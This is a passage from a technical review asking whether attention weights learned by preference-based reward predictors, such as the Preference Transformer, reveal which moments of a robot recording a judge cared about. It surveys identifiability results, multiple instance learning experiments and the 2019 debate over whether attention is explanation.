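The best reply to the argument so far is that training may not find these other solutions, even though they exist. Limited capacity, penalties on large parameters and the path that training takes could all favour sensible attention weights.

There is some mathematics behind it. If the weights come from a single softmax, a small increase in the raw number e(t) changes the score at the rate

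w(t)·(r(t) − S)

When a judge rejects a segment, training lowers the segment's score, partly by moving attention weight towards steps whose rewards are below the segment's average. It moves weight towards above-average steps when the judge prefers the segment. The peaks should therefore tend to fall on steps to which the model already gives unusually high or low rewards, which could well explain a spike at a flip.

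The same process can also preserve a chance result from early in training. A step with a large weight has more influence on the score, so training changes its reward faster, which can increase its weight further. If the last step happens to get an extreme reward early on, most of the weight may end up on that step, while a second training run may put it on a different one.

Several theorems show that attention can learn to select the relevant items. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which one item in a sequence determines the output. That item's position varies at random, but a linear function of the items reveals it. The paper proves that a simplified attention model learns this structure in training and approaches the best possible accuracy. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*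 (2025) studies an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. It proves that the attention parameters select the relevant items if they settle into a direction.

These results depend on strong assumptions about the data. The 2025 proof assumes that every sequence contains exactly one relevant item and that this item agrees with the label. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), which also studies single-location regression, acknowledges that without additional structure there is "little hope to retrieve the relevant token". It therefore either marks the relevant item with a signal in a fixed hidden direction or defines it as the item that best matches that direction.

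Recordings of robots don't fit these assumptions well. A robot that stays down after a flip leaves many relevant steps instead of one, and the judge may also weigh the fall against progress towards the goal. Since the causal stage copies information forwards, even an event that lasts a single step can be visible in every later summary. A preference for simple solutions could favour the last step, because a small network can more easily detect that the robot is on its back at the end than identify when it fell.

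### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

We can get unique answers by assuming more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Each reward depends only on the current transition, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted at a known rate. If such judges compare clips of every length, infinitely often, their choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Roughly, a 60-step clip and the same clip cut to 59 steps differ in score only because of the reward at step 60, so how often the judges choose each clip gives the size of that reward.

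If the judges see only whole recordings from the start, we can no longer tell from their choices when a reward arrives. If we add a penalty when the robot enters a state and reverse it when the robot leaves, the two cancel apart from discounting. The penalty for flipping can therefore move to when the robot enters a corner where it might flip, and be reversed if the robot gets out safely. Kim and colleagues used segments that started at various points but were all 100 steps long, and Skalse and colleagues leave limits on length to future work.

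These results fix the weights in advance, so there is no learned weight curve to interpret. Removing memory from the rewards while still learning the weights would not be enough, because the weights can depend on the whole segment. For example, rewards of 1, −2, 1 and 1 with weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 also give a weighted sum of −1.1.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps learned weights and still proves uniqueness, for models that find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. After each step of a solution, the model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Its only training label is whether the final answer was right. This is multiple instance learning, in which a model learns about single items from labels on whole collections. Here the items are partial solutions, each running from the start to some step.

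Jia and colleagues assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. An error in a partial solution remains as further steps are added, so the last partial solution always has the same label as the whole. A model can therefore fit every training label using only the last step.

This happened when Jia and colleagues tried max pooling, which uses the highest error probability in a solution as the prediction for the whole. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd, a dataset of 445,000 solutions. The model's ability to locate errors first improved and then collapsed. On 1,024 incorrect solutions, its average error probability ended up near zero at the early steps and rose sharply at the last one. Ordinary training had produced essentially the same pattern as the flat predictor, which puts everything at the end. Jia and colleagues expect attention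 pooling to fail in a similar way, though the collapse they document is for max pooling.

Their alternative calculates the weights from the predictions themselves. With p(t) for the error probability at step t and a constant α called the temperature,

w(t) = exp(p(t)/α) / [exp(p(1)/α) + … + exp(p(T)/α)]

and the prediction for the whole solution is w(1)·p(1) + … + w(T)·p(T). A small α brings this close to the maximum and a large one close to the plain average.

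In a four-step solution whose mistake is at step 3, with α at 0.2, correct predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the whole solution an error probability of 0.993. Flagging only the last step gives 0.980, which fits the label slightly less well, so training favors flagging step 3 too. But flagging all four steps gives 1, which fits best. Only other solutions can keep the model from learning to do that. If the same correct opening also appears in solutions that turn out right, flagging it there fits their labels worse.

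The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how often this happens. There must be a fixed number M such that, for any set of error-free partial solutions, the full solutions containing at least one of them are at most M times as likely to be wrong as right. If this holds and the number of steps has a limit, there is a temperature small enough that the true labels are the only predictions that minimise the expected penalty, ignoring partial solutions that occur with probability zero. A second theorem shows that if a sequence of models approaches the minimum penalty, its predictions approach the true labels.

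How small the temperature α must be depends on M and on the number of steps. For solutions of up to ten steps and M equal to 10, the conditions in the proof require α to be below about 0.1, and they never allow a value above 0.5. Jia and colleagues used 1.0 in their main experiments. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still be sound at 1.0, but the theorem doesn't cover those results. Jia and colleagues also point out that the theorem describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

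They chose a temperature of 1.0 by testing on one part of ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in each solution. They explain that held-out labels on whole solutions could not have shown which temperature was best for locating errors. So even this method needed some labels on individual steps.

To compare pooling methods, the researchers took 30,000 solutions with human-marked errors, half of them containing a mistake, and kept only the label for each solution as a whole. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each method and tested it on ProcessBench, where the score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first error in wrong solutions and its accuracy at recognising correct ones. With α at 0.2, their method averaged 64.3 and came close to a model trained on labels for every step. It beat the plain average of predictions, attention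 pooling and two other methods. One of those two, conjunctive pooling, multiplies separately learned attention weights by separate predictions, much as the Preference Transformer does.

Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they calculate each training update, which accounts for part of the gain. Without this change, the average fell to 62.5. If the weights aren't held constant, then when a solution is wrong, steps the model already flags get a stronger push and the other steps get a weaker or even reversed one, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. The method still averaged 62.0 when 20% of the supposedly correct solutions contained an error, which violates its central assumption. On a dataset of reasoning in 14 subjects, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on step labels.

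The result from Jia and colleagues is good evidence that labels on whole sequences can locate the steps that matter, but it may not apply to human judgments of robot behaviour. They know the rule that turns step labels into a label for the whole sequence, whereas nobody knows how a judge combines a fall, a detour and some progress. Their labels also rate each sequence on its own, while a judge who picks the better of two bad clips has not called either good.

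Even in their model, the largest weight may not fall on the mistake. In one of their examples, the task is to find distinct whole numbers that multiply to 84 and have the smallest possible sum. The solution goes wrong at step 3 by using 2 twice. The model's error probabilities for the four steps are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. Since the weights rise with the probabilities, step 4 gets more weight than step 3. The jump in probability from step 2 to step 3 shows where the mistake is.

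### Do choices fix even the score?

The argument so far has granted that choices at least fix the score differences, and that these reflect how much better the judge thinks one segment is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, questions this too. Xing models the logarithm of the odds of a choice as

η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better one option is on full consideration, β is how well the judge perceives the difference, and η is a bias, for example towards whichever option appears first. The "attention" in Xing's title is the judge's, so β has nothing to do with a network's attention weights.

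Choices reveal only the total, so if judges pick one robot 60% of the time, we learn only that the log-odds are about 0.4. With no bias, Δ could be 0.4 and fully visible, or 4 and only a tenth visible. For example, a leg passing through a wall might matter a great deal to a judge who noticed it but barely affect the choices. Xing proves that if the biases can take any values, every combination of rewards and β values can fit the observed choices.

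When some differences are easier to see than others, the fitted scores can even end up in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and judges choose the better option more often than not in every pair. But the difference between B and C is much easier to see, so the log-odds of choosing B over C are five times the log-odds of the correct choice in the other two pairs. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then put B above A. The same could happen with robots if one pair differs by a conspicuous flip and another by a slightly slower walk.

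Some real comparisons do not fit a single score per option. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds followed a circular pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. Uneven perception is one possible cause, but Xing notes that pooling many voters and questions can have the same effect.

Xing suggests recording more than the judge's choice. In an older dataset, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same physical difference varied by a factor of six. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest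 differences. Response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a difference the judge found hard to see, although judging tilted bars is much simpler than judging robots. They cannot show which moment of a recording mattered, because each one covers the whole comparison.

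## Tests on tasks where the decisive moments are known

Judges' choices don't determine a predictor's attention weights, but training might still produce sensible ones. Researchers can test this by building a task in which they know which items decide the label, training a model without that information, and checking its weights against those items. Most such tests use collections of digits, cells or tissue patches, and only a few use anything like a recording.

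### One label for many items

A drug molecule can take several shapes, and it works if at least one of them fits its target. A laboratory may know that the molecule works without knowing which shape was responsible. Learning from such data is multiple instance learning, the problem that Jia and colleagues' error-finding models also faced. Researchers call each collection of items a bag. In the standard version each item has a hidden label y of 0 or 1, and the label of a bag with K items is

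Y = max(y(1), …, y(K))

so a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. The model has to predict the labels of new bags, and researchers often also want to know which items made a bag positive.

A recorded segment poses the same kind of problem, with time steps as the items and one verdict for all of them. It is harder than the standard problem because the judge's rule is unknown, the verdict is relative, and the order of the steps can matter. A negative label is also less informative. In the standard problem, it means that every item in the bag is negative, since a single positive item would have made the bag positive. But a judge can reject a segment without objecting to every step in it.

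The claim that attention finds the decisive items goes back to Ilse, Tomczak and Welling's *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). Their network turns each item into a list of numbers, gives each list a softmax weight, and passes the weighted average to a classifier. They wrote that high weights should ideally go to the items whose hidden label is 1. In their first demonstration, a bag of handwritten digits is positive if it contains a 9, and they show a bag of 13 digits in which every 9 has a high weight. In the second, a bag is an image of colon tissue cut into patches around the cell nuclei, and it is positive if any nucleus belongs to an epithelial cell, the type from which colon cancer develops. The heatmap of the weights looks much like the map of epithelial cells.

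This is better evidence than the Preference Transformer's weight curves, because the right answer does not depend on what the viewer finds striking, but it still consists of examples. The tissue dataset gives the type of 22,444 nuclei, so Ilse and colleagues could have measured how well the weights matched these labels over all the images, but they measured only how well the model classified bags. Their heatmap also stretches the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, which makes even nearly equal weights look very different. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) instead displays two models' heatmaps on a shared colour scale, and there the weights from one version of Ilse and colleagues' mechanism often look close to uniform.

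### The same model, trained a hundred times

The most thorough measurement is by Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?* They built bags of 250 items from three types of data:

- random points in four dimensions, from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with different centres;
- images of handwritten digits, with 3 and 9 as the relevant ones;
- real cells from breast tumours, each described by measurements of 27 proteins.

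For each type, they used three rules. Under the standard "any" rule, a bag is positive if it contains an item of the relevant kind. The other two rules involve two relevant kinds. Under the "both" rule, a bag is positive if it contains both kinds, and under the "one only" rule, it is positive if it contains exactly one of them.

For each of the nine tasks, they searched many network designs and training settings and kept the five configurations that classified bags best. This imitates a researcher who doesn't know which items matter and can select models only by accuracy. They then trained each configuration from 100 different random starting points, or seeds, for a total of 4,500 models.

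They measure attention quality by the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item in a positive bag gets a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. This is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. They count a model as poor if it scores about 0.65 or less. The last column of the table covers ensembles, which average the weights of 20 models drawn from several configurations.

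| Data | Rule | Mean attention quality | Correlation with accuracy | Poor single models | Poor ensembles of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian points | any | 0.75 | 0 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian points | both | 0.59 | 0.50 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian points | one only | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | any | 0.80 | −0.03 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | one only | 0.84 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0% |
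| Tumour cells | any | 0.76 | 0 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | both | 0.75 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | one only | 0.77 | 0.04 | 10.7% | 0% |

On average, the weights carry information about which items matter. Some of the means are also better than they look. In the first task, relevant and irrelevant points overlap so much that even someone who knew both distributions exactly could score only 0.92. Haab and colleagues conclude that attention is usually meaningful, which seems fair for seven of the nine tasks.

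However, accuracy doesn't reveal the exceptions. In seven tasks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its attention quality was close to zero. In two of those seven, every model classified every validation bag correctly, so accuracy could not distinguish good attention from bad. Haab and colleagues enter the correlation as 0 and call these cases silent failures.

In some accurate models, attention weights were worse than guessing at identifying the decisive items. Haab and colleagues also took the most accurate tenth of the models in each configuration and recorded the gap between the best and worst attention quality. For one configuration on the digits, the gap was 0.83. Since no model can score above 1, the worst of these models scored at most 0.17, which means it consistently gave larger weights to the irrelevant digits than to the decisive ones.

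The design of the bags suggests why this can happen. Under the "any" rule, about half the items in a positive bag are relevant. In the Gaussian task, relevant points average 1 on each of the four coordinates and irrelevant ones average 0, so the plain average is about 0.5 over a positive bag and about 0, give or take 0.06, over a negative bag. A model with flat weights can tell the two apart almost perfectly, so the training penalty does not require the attention to find the relevant points. The evidence is similarly redundant when a robot flips at step 60 and stays down, because 41 of the 100 steps show that something went wrong.

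Haab and colleagues report that their results hold for other proportions of relevant items, except extreme ones, such as very small proportions. A judgment based on a single step out of 100 may be such a case. With only one relevant step, accurate predictions would depend more on the model giving weight to the right step, but it would also be harder for the model to learn which step that is.

In other respects, Haab and colleagues' tasks are easier than recordings. Their network processes each item separately before averaging, so each weight applies to one item, whereas the Preference Transformer's weights apply to summaries of everything up to that point. Their setup is harder in one respect, because the network has further layers after the weighted average and the Preference Transformer does not.

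### What agreement between seeds can show

Averaging the weights of 20 models from several configurations removed the poor results in seven of the nine tasks. Averaging 20 runs of a single configuration was less reliable. It did not change the share of poor results in the first Gaussian task, and under the "both" rule 32% of the Gaussian ensembles were still poor. Averaging helps when runs go wrong in different ways, but runs of a single configuration can all go wrong in the same way.

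Researchers can compare training runs without knowing the right answer, so they can use this check with human judges too. If 20 preference predictors trained on the same choices put their peaks at 20 different steps, each peak is mostly a product of the seed. If they all peak at step 60, chance is unlikely to explain it. But the predictors share an architecture and a set of recordings, and either could produce a peak at step 60 regardless of what the judge cared about. The model that Jia and colleagues trained with max pooling pushed its error predictions to the last step of a solution, a shortcut that was available with every seed. Seeing 20 such models agree might make a researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

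### Later tests on digits and tissue

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, tested attention on bags of digits in which some digits count for a label and others count against it. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 are positive, 5, 7 and 9 are negative, and the label depends on whether the bag contains more distinct positive digits than negative ones. This is similar to how a judge weighs progress towards the goal against a stumble. The researchers trained each model 30 times and measured whether an explanation ranked the supporting digits highest and the opposing digits lowest.

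Attention did badly on this measure. In the model based on Ilse and colleagues' design, attention scored 0.45 on the task with positive and negative digits, compared with 0.42 for random numbers. The best method, which calculates how the output changes as the input moves away from a neutral baseline, scored 0.93. On another task, where the model classified the bags perfectly, attention scored 0.53 and random numbers scored 0.31. The researchers' own method, which traces the output back through the network and divides it among the items, scored 0.91.

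The measure itself accounts for part of this. Attention weights are always positive, so a digit that counts strongly against the label can get a large weight, which the measure treats as an error. In a preference predictor, multiplying each weight by its reward partly fixes this, because rewards can be negative. Hense and colleagues also tested a broadly similar model, whose output is the sum of one contribution per item. On the task with positive and negative digits, its attention scored 0.48 and its contributions scored 0.68, though the contributions were erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs. A plot of w(t)·r(t) would therefore probably be a better guide than the weight curve, although adding a constant to every reward changes the products.

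In pathology, attention can be tested on real images where the answer is known. CAMELYON16 contains about 400 lymph node slides, some with breast cancer metastases, and includes labels for individual patches. *Sm* (2024) compared these patch labels with the attention of several models trained only on whole-slide labels. Two transformer models gave low attention to both cancerous and healthy patches, and another model gave high attention to both. Attention matched the patch labels better when the method pushed neighbouring patches towards similar values. A similar constraint might help with recordings, where neighbouring steps usually belong to the same event, although it would blur a decisive moment that lasts only a step or two.

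When attention doesn't match the patch labels, the attention may misrepresent what the model relies on, or the model may rely on something other than the cancer. To separate these explanations, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, added text, blur or a red pen line to patches of the cancer slides only, so that a model could learn the mark instead of the disease. They then took the test slides where adding the marks changed the model's prediction and checked whether marked patches were over-represented among the fifth of patches with the most attention.

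Marked patches were generally overrepresented among the patches with the most attention, and increasingly so as the number of marked patches and slides went up. The result varied with the type of mark, and text stood out more than blur or pen lines when few slides had marks. This supports the first link, from attention weights to what the model relied on, in a case where the researchers knew that the marks had swayed the model. However, the test is easy to pass. If half the patches on a slide have marks, only slightly more than half of its top patches need to have them.

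Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, reach a more negative conclusion from a much larger comparison, covering 60 combinations of dataset, image encoder and architecture. They measure how the prediction changes as they remove patches, rather than checking attention against a planted answer. On that test, attention fell into the same group as a random ordering, though it was more competitive in classification tasks than in predicting survival or a continuous quantity. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* also reports that attention maps often highlight regions with no direct influence on the prediction. Attention may have done better in Albuquerque and colleagues' test because their marks are conspicuous and have one simple meaning. A robot flipping over is arguably more like a pen mark than like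 the subtle tissue patterns in the survival tasks, so the pessimistic results may not fully apply to it.

### Recordings with a known rule

Tests on ordered data are rarer. *Decision Transformer* (2021) includes a task in which an agent must pick up a key and later reach a door. When a transformer was trained to predict the outcome, its attention weights were highest near those two events. This is correct, because the rules of the task make both events decisive, but the plot of these weights covers only one successful episode.

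A dataset from time series classification is also suitable for larger tests. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) treats each time point as an item and its attention weight as a measure of importance. One of its designs, conjunctive pooling, resembles the Preference Transformer. *Sea-Net* (2026), another method for the same problem, tests explanations on artificial web-traffic data in which a pattern that indicates the label occurs within a single window. Training uses only the label of the whole series, and the window's position is used afterwards to score the explanation. Pairs of such series, with a simulated judge choosing between them, would make an easy first test for a preference predictor.

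The closest work to human judgment is by Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They were the ones to point out that learning rewards from labelled recordings is a multiple instance problem. Their simulated judge has a memory h, which changes as the recording goes on, and the value of a step depends on it:

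G = R(s(1), a(1), h(1)) + … + R(s(H), a(H), h(H))

Here s(t) and a(t) are the state and action at step t, h(t) is the memory after the update for that step, and G is the judge's rating of the whole recording. The model learns from G and never receives the rewards R or the memory.

They used five tasks. In four of them an agent moves around a square and earns reward in a treasure zone:

- Timer: the treasure costs a point per step until step 50 and earns one afterwards.
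- Moving: the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- Key: the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
- Charger: the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth, a spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, and then take off and hover.

Their best model carries a small memory from one step to the next, predicts a reward at each step, and adds up the rewards. On average across the tasks, it recovered both the ratings and the hidden rewards most accurately. It was also fairly robust to wrong labels. In nearly all the tests, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as a memoryless model with clean labels.

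Results on the Key task suggest, however, that a model can predict a judge's ratings very well and still be mostly wrong about which steps earned them. Early and colleagues tested a different model that predicted only the total rating, and they calculated its reward at each step as the change in the predicted total. Its mean squared error on ratings was 0.36, slightly lower than their best model's 0.39 and far lower than the memoryless model's 7.76. But its error on the rewards was 0.010, though this varied a good deal between the ten runs. That was about the same as the memoryless model's 0.011 and ten times the best model's 0.001.

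It is encouraging that the best model recovered the rewards, since a model with memory could have put the whole rating on the last step. One likely reason it didn't is that Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers, which they knew were enough to track the hidden state in each task but which left little room for a running total. The Preference Transformer has no such limit, because its summary of the last step can draw directly on every earlier step.

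But recovering rewards here doesn't show that a model can recover weights, because the simulated judge and all of these models add up rewards with equal weights. Splitting the score into weights and rewards adds a degree of freedom that this experiment did not test.

Even a perfect reward curve can fail to show the decisive moment. In the Key task, the step where the agent picks up the key has a true reward of zero. All the reward comes later, in the treasure zone, and an agent without the key earns none. Finding the moment of pickup therefore requires looking at the model's memory. When Early and colleagues plotted it, the states before and after the pickup formed separate groups.

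### A recovery test for preference predictors

None of these experiments compares a preference predictor's learned weights with those of a judge who actually used weights. Such a test would be fairly simple to set up. The researcher chooses a true reward and a true weight for each step, and a simulated judge scores each segment by the weighted sum of its rewards. The judge then chooses between two segments with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the predictor trains only on the choices. At least three judges seem necessary. One weights every step equally, one puts all the weight on the worst moment, and one judges a segment by its end.

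The test needs recordings on which these judges disagree. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while walking, −3 when it flips over at step 60, and −1 per step while on its back. In one segment it stays down, and in another it is walking again from step 80. Each is compared with a segment of a slow walker that earns 0.1 at every step.

| Simulated judge | Stays down | Gets up | Slow walker |
|---|---|---|---|
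| Equal weights | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Worst moment only | −3 | −3 | 0.10 |
| Last ten steps only | −1 | 1 | 0.10 |

If no robot in the training data gets up after flipping, the second and third judges both tend to reject any robot that flips. Their choices then look much the same, although one bases its choices only on step 60 and the other only on steps 91 to 100. A predictor can distinguish the two judges only if some recordings separate the flip from the ending.

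All three judges should label the same pairs of recordings, and the researcher should train perhaps 100 predictors for each judge, as Haab and colleagues did. Their measure of separation can be used unchanged for the second and third judges. It doesn't work for the equal-weight judge, who has no irrelevant steps, so the researcher would instead measure how far each learned weight is from 1/100. The researcher might also compare the contributions w(t)·(r(t) − S) with the judge's own, since a predictor may get these right while its weights are wrong. The share of seeds that fail matters as much as the average, because a researcher who trains only one predictor sees the result of only one seed.

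Comparing the three weight curves for a single recording would be most informative. If the curve spikes at the flip whichever judge supplied the labels, the spike comes from the recording or the architecture. If the curve is flat for the first judge, spikes at the flip for the worst-moment judge, and moves to the end for the third, the weights are tracking the judge. The equal-weight curve would come from the weights for scripted labels, which Kim and colleagues left out.

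A good result would show that this architecture, with this much data, can recover a judge's weighting from choices alone, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. It would not show that the same curve is right for a person. The simulated judge has fixed weights for each segment and rewards that depend only on what the predictor receives. A person may care about something in the video that is missing from the joint readings, or may watch for different things depending on the rival. People may also not average at all. For example, Kim and colleagues' instruction about falls is a rule of priority, which may not correspond to any single set of weights.

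Early and colleagues list further differences between simulated and human labels. Their simulated judge gives each recording a number, which is much more informative than a choice between two recordings. Human labels are also scarcer and noisier. Of these differences, their experiments included only noise.

A bad result would carry over to human judges more readily than a good one, because if the weights can't recover the moments used by a simulated judge that follows a one-line formula, there is little reason to trust them with a person. An intermediate test would use real people who have been told exactly how to judge, for example by the last second only. Their choices would reflect human perception and error, but the researcher would still know roughly which moments should have high weights.

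## Experiments on whether attention explains a model's output

Tests with planted answers show whether attention weights fall on the right items. Language researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a model's own output depends on the items with high weights. This is the first of the two links between a weight curve and a judge, and three papers from 2019 defined the dispute about it. Their models classify text or answer questions about it, so how far the results apply to a predictor that averages rewards depends on how those models differ from it.

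### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. They tested this on tasks that included rating film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news articles, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about a text.

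Their main model resembles the Preference Transformer in outline. An encoder turns each word into a summary, attention takes a weighted average of the summaries, and a final layer uses the average to make a prediction. The encoder is a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that run through the text in opposite directions, so each word's summary can contain information from the whole text. For comparison they also trained a version whose encoder processes each word on its own.

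They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in the output. They compared these measures with the attention weights using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On film reviews, tau between the weights and the gradient was about 0.37, which means they agreed on the order of roughly 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

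With the BiLSTM encoder, tau between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all the datasets, and tau with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When the encoder processed each word on its own, tau with the gradient ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, so its lowest value was above the BiLSTM's highest.

The second expectation often failed too. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, leaving the summaries unchanged, and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same (within one percentage point in the classification tasks). They measured this difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets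 that put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the highest original weight is on "waste" and the highest alternative weight is on "was", but the model's output is 0.01 with either set.

Diabetes was an exception. When a discharge summary supported the diagnosis, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find different weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are almost enough to decide these cases. A flip might be as decisive in a recording if the robot gets up again. If it stays down, the evidence is spread over 41 steps, which is more like the film reviews.

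Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the summaries that the final layer needs, and did not consider the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible classes.

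Some of these models average over sentences. In those with a recurrent encoder, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. This is surprising, because these models typically average over ten or fewer sentences. Part of the explanation is that several sentences in a question may each reveal that it is about sport.

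Serrano and Smith then erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight did better. In each of the 16 models with encoders that they trained, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better still. In models that average over words after a recurrent encoder, the prediction often didn't change until a very large share of the words had been erased.

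The encoder again affected the results. Predictions changed sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without one, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better. These models were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts importance noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

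### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its weights with an attention layer that was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with numbers that no attention layer had produced, solving for them separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other weights give the same output.

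Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the model with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. The first two rows of the table show the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
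| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Word-by-word model, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Word-by-word model, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On two news datasets not shown in the table, using equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from the later tests, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the dataset of single sentences, which was a borderline case.

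Next they trained eight models from different random seeds. On the single sentences, the weights hardly depended on the seed. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives look less remarkable. Haab and colleagues later found the same kind of variation in their tests with known answers.

For the third test, they looked for alternative weights by training a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights. For each text, the training penalty is

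difference in predictions − λ · difference in weights

where the constant λ controls how hard training pushes the weights apart. This is a much fairer test, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. Adversaries still existed. On all four datasets, one reached an average divergence above 0.4 without losing accuracy. On film reviews, a larger λ raised the divergence to 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the adversary still had an F1 score of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed the original finding in a weaker form. For any given divergence, their adversaries had to change the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did.

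The last test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The BiLSTM's weights did, and they helped more than the weights the simpler model learned in its own training. The adversary's weights mostly made the simpler model much worse. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights but 0.700 with weights from the adversary with an F1 score of 0.905. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

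This is the best evidence for attention in the 2019 papers. It shows that ordinary training produced weights that contain information about individual words, even though it could have produced others. But it doesn't show that the BiLSTM's output depends on those words. The weights may also contain more than each word's importance. The BiLSTM computes them after processing the whole text, so if it has already identified a review as positive, it can put the weight on a positive word, which in effect gives the simpler model the answer.

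### What an explanation has to do

Most of the disagreement is about what the experiments would need to show. Jain and Wallace think an explanation should be close to unique. If weights on "waste" and weights on "was" lead to the same output, a heatmap that highlights "waste" cannot establish that the model called the review negative because of that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The model did compute its output with those weights, and that remains true even if other weights would lead to the same output. Jain and Wallace partly concede this, accepting that some users may be content with a sufficient explanation and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

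Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right about a single trained model, but uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to learn about a judge. Two predictors can fit the same choices equally well while their attention peaks at different steps, so the choices give no reason to attribute one curve rather than the other to the judge, even if each curve correctly describes its own predictor. One can still argue from what training tends to find, and the test with the simpler model supports that argument, but it concerns training rather than the judge.

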